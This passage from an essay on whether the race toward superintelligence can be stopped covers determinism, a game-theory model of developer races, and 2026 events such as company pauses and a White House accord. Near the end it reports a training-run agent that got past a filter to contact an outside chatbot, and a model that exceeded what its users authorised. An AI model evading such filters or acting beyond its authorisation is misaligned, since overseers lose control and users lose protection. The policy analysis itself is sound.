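Jedlička also recognises a weaker form of technological determinism, in which society influences technology but technical momentum has more influence. He thinks the two gradual accounts remain essentially deterministic. Yet the main causes in *Gradual Disempowerment* are social, so if the account is deterministic, it is closer to economic determinism. Companies adopt AI because their rivals do, and governments neglect citizens they no longer need.

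Jedlička refers to the political theorist Langdon Winner for the view that technology is autonomous. Winner's book *Autonomous Technology* (1977) examined the long-standing fear that technology is out of control. He took the fear seriously but did not simply endorse it, and he did not suppose that machines have a will of their own. One of his explanations is "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they have. For instance, a hospital might buy software that measures the length of appointments and gradually come to treat short appointments as the aim. Its managers could change course at any time, but they have stopped asking what the appointments are for.

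Winner's idea allows for a position between determinism and confidence in human control. People may have the power to direct a technology but fail to use it for so long that the result looks inevitable. This resembles gradual disempowerment, except that in Winner's case people still have the power and could use it again, while Kulveit and his co-authors expect them to lose it.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil studied how often writers on existential risk from AI discuss society at all. In September 2024 they searched two large academic databases for papers that mention AI together with human extinction, catastrophic risk or uncontrollable systems. They got 233 results and kept 81 papers after removing duplicates and papers that said little about the subject. At least two of the three researchers read each paper they kept.

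They report that almost none of the papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as investment, politics, chips, data and server farms. Most treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing. The few exceptions included Thorstad's paper on bottlenecks and one by Leggett, who compares uncontrollable AI to an economic system that already pursues returns on capital whatever the effect on people.

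This is good evidence of a habit in the academic literature, though Bareis and colleagues give no exact count. Their sample leaves out books, blogs and reports, where much of the debate takes place, so it excludes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *AI 2027*, which depicts political struggles. They acknowledge that the databases miss some of the literature, and suspect that critical authors publish elsewhere.

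A paper that asks whether a superintelligent system would resist being switched off may not need to discuss the supply of chips. The omission matters when an author also estimates how likely a catastrophe is or when it will happen, because politics and investment affect both. Bareis and his co-authors found that such estimates were very common.

A different study looked at how much influence writers think people have. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three groups that disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy. They chose one manifesto-like text for each group:

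- *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of human extinction
- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster technological progress
- the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms to marginalised groups

They asked the same questions about each text, covering the future hoped for or feared, the view of the social order, the role of science, and whether people can still change the direction of AI. The table shows their findings on the last question.

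| Text | Expected future | Condition | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Disempowerment or extinction | Unless development stops in time | Governments, together |
| Andreessen | Growth and abundance | If regulators don't interfere | Entrepreneurs and engineers |
| DAIR | Deeper inequality | Unless people reorganise research and resist harmful systems | Marginalised communities and researchers who work with them |

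Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its preferred remedy. This is too broad a use of the word. A doctor who tells a patient that he will die without an operation isn't a fatalist, and neither is MIRI when it predicts extinction unless governments act. MIRI would have no reason to publish its warning if it thought nobody could respond.

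Oldenburg and Papyshev are more convincing on the narrower point that each text presents only a few kinds of people as able to change the future, and dismisses or ignores the rest. A citizen who accepts MIRI's view can do little except press her government to act, while one who accepts Andreessen's should mostly keep out of the way. The study can't show how common these attitudes are because it covers only one text per group, chosen for its prominence, and Oldenburg and Papyshev describe it as a snapshot.

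Belief in inevitability extends beyond writers on the singularity. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite work by Bareis and Katzenbach on AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and used this as a reason for leadership and intervention. A government can therefore believe that a technology is inevitable and still believe that it can do a great deal about the consequences.

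### AI as a normal technology

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that society will set the pace of change. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

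Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Methods may improve quickly, but adoption depends on how fast people, organisations and laws can change. Factory owners at first gained little from electric motors, because their buildings and routines suited steam engines. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their factories and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, with the slowest change where mistakes are dangerous.

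Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as AI does more of the work, more and more jobs will consist of controlling it, by specifying tasks and monitoring results. People would do less of the work themselves but would still choose the goals and be able to stop the process. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think controllers must be as intelligent as the system they control. Engineers already limit what a machine can reach, add automatic cut-offs and audit its behaviour.

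Kulveit and his co-authors give a reason to doubt that these jobs would last. A company that pays people to check every decision has higher costs than one that checks only a few, so competition may reduce control to whatever customers or regulators insist on. In a small example of this, human review became less common as output grew at the software company that He and colleagues studied. But quality didn't clearly suffer, so Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the company had found a cheaper way to keep control.

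Other critics question the comparison with electricity. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, and his colleagues replied in 2025 that AI is spreading much faster than earlier technologies. An employee can start using a chatbot without asking anyone, whereas no employee could electrify a factory alone. This speeds up individual use more than it speeds up the reorganisation of companies, which was the slow part of adopting electricity.

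A joint account published later that year set out where *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agreed. Both accepted that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning roughly AI that can do nearly everything people can, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether such systems will arrive soon, which can't be settled by evidence that hospitals and law firms are slow to change.

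Slow adoption is also least likely inside AI companies, where it would matter most for an intelligence explosion. These companies are the first to use their own systems, and they don't need to persuade cautious customers or wait for new buildings. Anthropic, for example, handed most of its coding to Claude in little more than a year. A hospital may protect its patients by taking ten years to adopt the same technology, but that delay doesn't give anyone a say in what AI companies build in the meantime.

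## Whether competition removes the choice to stop

The people who run AI companies are the fastest to adopt their own systems and could also be the fastest to stop building them. Many who accept this think it makes no difference, because a company that stopped would only lose its lead to a rival. On this view, people keep acting throughout the process but can't coordinate to choose differently. This could be true even of people who see the danger clearly and have the means to act. Vinge relied on this idea in 1993 when he wrote that a country banning automation would only ensure that someone else got it first.

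### How competition narrows choice

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now directs work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, set out the argument carefully in his 2015 article *On Technological Determinism*. He noticed that scholars' conclusions about technology depend on the scale they study. Those who study a single invention in detail find people making decisions based on their ideas and interests, and many of these scholars dismiss determinism as a straw man. Those who study centuries find steady trends that nobody seems to have chosen. Dafoe thinks both groups can be right at their own scale.

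In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he compared them to scientists studying waves. Some find that wind makes ripples, and others that stones do. Another notices that the water is highest when the moon is overhead, which is a real pattern even if nobody can yet explain how the moon could move water.

Dafoe attributes the long trends in technology to military and economic competition. When a new technology appears, each group can adopt it, ignore it or ban it. If adopting it makes one group richer or stronger, that group can put pressure on the others, who then adopt it too or lose resources to the first group. A historian had written that technology merely opens a door and doesn't force people to do anything. Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

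Competition can shape decisions without many actual defeats, because governments and companies can imagine losing to a rival and change course beforehand. Engineers similarly test wings in a wind tunnel to learn that a design is bad without crashing a plane. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection. It makes competition hard to see in the historical record, because anyone who studies a decision closely will find ambition or fear in the people who made it, but no immediate threat from a rival.

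Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. He says the government gathered the gunsmiths and paid them not to make guns, until the country had forgotten how. This goes too far, since Japanese villagers kept many guns to protect their crops from animals, but Japan's weapons did fall far behind those of the West. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set out to learn all it could from Western industry. Dafoe concludes that Japan's choice lasted only as long as Western powers left it alone.

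How long a choice can last depends on the circumstances. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that the sea gave Japan far more freedom than a state on the Asian steppe would have had. Dafoe also cites Britain's local power stations, which a historian had argued suited British ideas of local democracy well. They survived until around the Second World War, when they became too expensive and Britain moved towards a national grid. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined and that the world shares more of a common culture than it did a century ago, both of which could leave societies more room to choose.

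Japan's policy of holding back a technology lasted two centuries, although it is usually cited as a warning against such attempts. People who want to delay superintelligence would welcome a delay of even twenty years.

The steamships also did what their captains wanted. Competition spreads a technology because it serves those who adopt it, and a superintelligent system that its developer couldn't control would not serve the developer for long. A defender of the argument can answer that competitors may discover this too late. Competition weeds out bad choices only after their results appear, and a permanent loss of control would happen only once, with nobody left to learn from it. This is a serious reply, and it means that people can avoid the outcome only if something like the wind tunnel convinces AI developers of the danger before they experience it.

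Dafoe also answers critics who say that talk of inevitability stops citizens from imagining alternatives. He thinks people who want to change history need to know which parts of it will be hard to change, or they will waste their effort. He applies the same caution to developing safety technologies before the dangerous ones, like inventing the seat belt before the car. This requires finding two workable paths that others aren't already following and predicting which ends better, and Dafoe considers both steps very hard. He still thinks the idea is important and says that the whole field of AI safety rests on it, so he doesn't believe that competition determines every outcome.

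### A race between two developers

In a simple game that illustrates what the argument requires, two AI developers each decide whether to race or to pace themselves. If both pace themselves, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2, because they spend more and neither ends up ahead. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1.

Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. It brings 4 instead of 3 if the rival paces, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. People who say that competition removes the choice to stop have this situation in mind.

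Now suppose that racing is dangerous, and that each developer that races costs both of them an expected 1.5.

| What the developers do | Payoffs without the danger | Payoffs with the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | Racer 4, other 1 | Racer 2.5, other −0.5 |
| Both race | 2 each | −1 each |

Pacing is now better whatever the rival does. A developer that paces gets 3 instead of 2.5 if its rival paces, and −0.5 instead of −1 if its rival races. This is true even though neither developer has become more generous or signed an agreement. In this game, racing gains a developer 1 before counting the harm its own racing does to it, so it will stop racing as soon as it believes that harm will exceed 1.

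Vinge thought progress would continue even if every government were in "deadly fear" of the singularity. But governments that afraid would put the cost well above 1, and in this game they would stop. The AI researcher Katja Grace argued similarly in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that even a purely selfish competitor has no reason to race if the winner's AI would kill the winner too.

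Much therefore depends on how large each developer believes the risk is. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of them 30. An expected cost of 1.5 then means that racing adds a 5% chance of catastrophe, and a developer should stop if it puts that added chance above about 3.3%. A developer that puts it at 2% will race. If its rival puts it at 5%, the rival will pace, fall behind and, by its own estimate, end up with −0.5. Racing too would not improve the rival's result. One optimistic developer is enough for the danger to remain, and disagreements about AI risk are much wider than 2% against 5%.

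Another assumption in the game is that a second racer adds as much danger as the first. If one uncontrolled system is enough for a catastrophe, the danger may be the same whether one developer races or both do. Each developer then loses 1.5 from the danger if anyone races. A developer who races alone still ends up with 2.5 and the other with −0.5, but if both race, each ends up with 0.5.

In this version a developer should do whatever it expects its rival to do. If the rival paces, the developer gets 3 by pacing and 2.5 by racing. If the rival races, it gets −0.5 by pacing and 0.5 by racing. A developer should therefore pace only if it thinks the chance that its rival will pace is above two-thirds. A widespread belief that the race is unstoppable can lower that estimate and so make a race more likely. Dafoe's critics have a point here, because talk of inevitability helps decide the outcome.

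More rivals make this harder. With four rivals, each 90% likely to pace and deciding independently, the chance that all four do so is 66%, just below what the developer needs. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a more complex race, in which teams can skimp on safety to go faster. They also found that the danger grows with the number of teams. It can grow, too, when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to skimp.

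An enforceable agreement can make pacing the better choice even in the first version of the game, in which racing carries no danger. If the penalty for racing is 4, inspectors need to catch only a little over a quarter of violations. But somebody has to be able to inspect and punish, and each side has to trust the inspectors. Armstrong and his co-authors' result suggests that inspectors should report whether a developer has broken the agreement, but not how far along the developer's work is.

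### Claims that it is too late

In February 2025, Elon Musk said, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." That June, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". The mathematician Klainerman (2026) quotes both remarks in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* and takes the event horizon to mean a point of no return. By the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, Altman was saying on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Musk agreed, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said instead that people were standing in its foothills.

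Klainerman doesn't believe anyone has crossed such a line. He writes that AI systems have improved parts of their own machinery, but under human direction, which is very different from a process that keeps itself going. He compares the problem to making a living cell from ordinary chemicals. Chemists have had a good deal of success with the separate components, but reactions that work alone can fail when other compounds are present. He expects that people will supply the new ideas behind major improvements in AI for the foreseeable future.

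If he is right, Altman's claim was premature. But his objection concerns what machines can do, and gives no reason to think that people could stop a self-sustaining process once somebody had built one. Axios also notes that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure. That doesn't quite refute Altman either, because people could keep doing these things after losing the ability to stop the process. Similarly, the crew of a spaceship could cross the horizon of a large enough black hole without noticing anything and go on steering for a while, even though they could no longer get out.

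A better test of whether developers can still stop is whether any of them have. Altman's own company stopped some of its most important training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. His 2025 essay also suggests that he thought people still had choices. He wanted developers to solve the problem of aligning AI with what people want, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. His phrase "event horizon" seems to have been a vivid way of saying that progress was fast.

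The economics writer Noah Smith makes a much more definite claim. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (February 2026), he wrote that humanity's destiny was "(mostly) out of our hands". In November, he argued in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that if an intelligence explosion is possible, "it's going to happen", and people can probably do little to affect how it turns out.

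Smith supposes that AI will set off an explosion once it reaches a certain level. If governments and laboratories halved the rate of progress, AI would reach that level later, perhaps in 2037 instead of 2032, or in 2030 instead of 2028. He thinks this would be a small gain for anyone who expects a catastrophe, since it would only give people a few more years with their families. Only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and he quotes Vinge to argue that a halt is impossible. He is slightly more hopeful than Vinge, since he thinks that sufficiently frightened people could slow AI down, but he doesn't "for one minute" believe they could stop it.

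Smith doesn't expect research on alignment to help, because an intelligence explosion would immediately outpace it. Superintelligent AI might then make great discoveries about alignment, but the AI itself would decide what to do with them.

The weakest step is the inference that a slowdown does not matter because it only delays the threshold. Halving the pace doubles the time left, whatever the date of the threshold, and the value of that time depends on what people do with it. Two extra years might be enough to negotiate a treaty or to build the means of inspecting data centres. Smith also considers only a slowdown that happens before the threshold. As in the earlier example of a limit on growth, developers who control the computing power could slow the process after the threshold, if they act early enough.

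Smith gives little support for his claim that a halt is impossible beyond Vinge's argument, which assumes that competitors gain by racing. But in Smith's own description of an intelligence explosion, the superintelligent AI decides everything for itself, so it is hard to see what the winner would gain.

His essay is also less fatalistic than its best-known sentence, because the claim that people can't do much applies to only one of the two futures he considers, the explosion. He suspects that even without an explosion, steady progress will produce superhuman machines in most fields within a few years, and that these might be just as dangerous. He allows that pacing might work then, because alignment research could keep up. He says only time will tell which future is coming.

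### Denials of inevitability

Some critics think claims like these have a political effect. James O'Sullivan, in the magazine Noema, argued that prophecies of superintelligence make the decisions of a few companies look inevitable and so protect those decisions from democratic argument. The motive behind a claim doesn't make it false, and Dafoe's mechanism would operate whether or not anyone benefited from believing in it. But O'Sullivan's criticism applies to company heads who call an outcome inevitable while their own companies spend billions to bring it about.

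The journalist Garrison Lovely has also argued that people can stop the development of human-level AI. The history of other technologies gives this some support, though easy examples such as human cloning are not the most useful. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries outlawed human cloning, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned child since. But a country gains almost no wealth or power from cloning people, so there was little competitive pressure to resist.

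Biological weapons are a harder case. The United States gave up its programme in 1969 without waiting for its rivals, and no rival overtook it as a result. It had nuclear weapons and considered biological ones of limited use, so stopping was in its interest. The Soviet Union signed an international ban in 1972, but the ban included no system of inspection, and the Soviets secretly built up an enormous programme. The advantage from AI looks much larger than the advantage from biological weapons did, so a country may be less willing to stop alone. But a ban on AI development should be easier to verify, because the largest data centres are far easier to find than a laboratory.

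Some people who expect a singularity also reject the claim that humans will be passive observers of it. David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, thinks that superintelligence could arrive within decades and that its effects depend on what people do before then. In *The Singularity Principles* (2022), he lists several habits of thought that he believes give the subject a bad name. One is "outcome determinism", the assumption that the result is already settled. He treats certainty about the date as a separate mistake.

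Ben Goertzel's contribution to the 2012 symposium on Chalmers's article proposed using a machine to do the stopping. His "AI Nanny" would be slightly more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. Its built-in goals would include preventing dangerous technologies, reducing disease and scarcity, and avoiding actions that most people would oppose if they knew of them in advance. It would strongly resist changing those goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, by which time people might understand what they were doing.

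In terms of the game, Goertzel replaces trust between rivals with an enforcer that can catch everyone. This deals with competition only after the machine exists. Somebody must first build it, ahead of rivals who are working on something more powerful, and get its goals right at the first attempt. Goertzel raised the idea as a question worth considering and knew how unattractive it would seem. It would also be an odd victory for human agency, because people would make one enormous decision and a machine would then prevent them from making certain others for up to two centuries.

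### What single companies stopped in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic made a change that fits the argument from competition almost exactly. The company, known for its concern about safety, decided that pausing development alone wasn't worth doing with rivals close behind. It had promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported that under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer do so unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

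Yet companies did stop some work later that year. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. Its own account, *Path to Astra*, says it also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, stopped training in its riskier environments.

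On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what its users had authorised.

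These decisions are good evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that a company in a race can't stop. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a planned product while it had several powerful competitors. The August pause didn't ruin the company either, since it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, on 3 September.

Such pauses are weaker evidence that a company would stop for everyone else's sake. An agent that breaks into another company's computers exposes its owner to lawsuits, investigations and angry customers, so much of the harm from carrying on would have fallen on OpenAI. A company might pause for that reason but continue research whose dangers fall mainly on other people. Two weeks is also too short to show whether competitors would overtake a company that stopped for a year.

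Other AI companies kept working. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident at OpenAI. METR's review that autumn found that the company's progress had sped up. Although each company had shown that it could stop for a while, nobody had shown that all of them could stop at once.

### Calls to slow the whole field

Demands for a general slowdown grew quickly in September. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence at the risk of human extinction. Klainerman reports that Coxon's posts had more than 170 million views within days and that researchers at Anthropic supported him. Also on the 8th, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Klainerman expects the alarm to grow into a movement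 like climate activism that demands an outright halt, and he plainly dislikes the prospect.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days later. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right".

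The leaders of competing companies had therefore said in public that they would prefer a slower race, as the developers in the first version of the game would. They promised the part that each could do alone. Evaluators inside a company don't slow it down, but they could later tell its rivals whether it was keeping an agreement. The treaty on biological weapons lacked such a check. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic. He implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its own model, Muse, over safety and security concerns.

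President Trump refused to slow AI development, saying on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI and signed a White House accord with the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. According to the Associated Press, the companies would in effect police themselves. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and none of its measures limits how fast a company may develop AI.

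A president who could ask Congress for a law and chooses not to has made a decision, and another president could decide differently, so none of this proves that nobody can slow AI down. The government was able to get the main American competitors to sign the same accord on the same day, but that doesn't show they would have signed one that required them to give something up.

The United States and China also agreed in late September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. Neither government accepted a limit on development, but they would need this kind of contact before they could agree on one, and Vinge's argument depends on rival states never reaching such an agreement.

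### The arguments of November

METR's findings about Anthropic made many people expect superintelligence sooner. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano predicted that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. Christiano still called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state.

Mowshowitz put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that people would lose control of the future that year. He added that companies or governments might still act together to slow or pause development, which would make his dates later. His forecast therefore depends partly on what people decide. Readers who see only the date can miss this and wrongly take "superintelligence in 2027" as a reason not to act.

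Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that superintelligence was arriving and that what people did over the next year would have great consequences, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". But he dismissed as "lazy" the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only remaining task is to make it safe, and he rejected any "handover" of society to AI.

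Wang thus accepts that people would lose control if nobody constrained the process, but denies that it has to be unconstrained. The next day, in another post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and that leaders mattered more than ever. He thought the whole industry would probably have to leave what he called the default path.

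The most specific proposal in Wang's posts came from Zuckerberg, who had called on every laboratory, including Meta's, to use the great majority of its computing power to serve customers rather than for recursive self-improvement. Outsiders could in principle check compliance, since the rule concerns how a company divides up its chips. The rule would suit Meta, which has billions of users to serve. It might also slow self-improvement less than it seems to, because a company can spend its customers' payments on more chips. If the supply grew enough, a tenth of it could still exceed the previous year's total.

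Politicians responded within hours. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, who said Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this couldn't wait until 2027. Senator Bernie Sanders said leading scientists were concerned and cited Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist. Hinton has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10–20%, and had recently warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.

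In the game with the shared danger, an added risk of 10% would be three times the level at which a selfish developer would stop. Hinton's estimate is for AI as a whole, not for the risk that any one company adds. Each company can tell itself that its own share is small, or even that it makes the world safer by being ahead of somebody worse. A law of the kind that Ansari wants would remove that calculation for the American companies, since none of them could gain by racing while the others obeyed. The American and Chinese governments would then be the main players. They have as much reason as the companies to fear falling behind, but they also have powers that the companies lack: they can control chip exports, inspect data centres at home and sign treaties.
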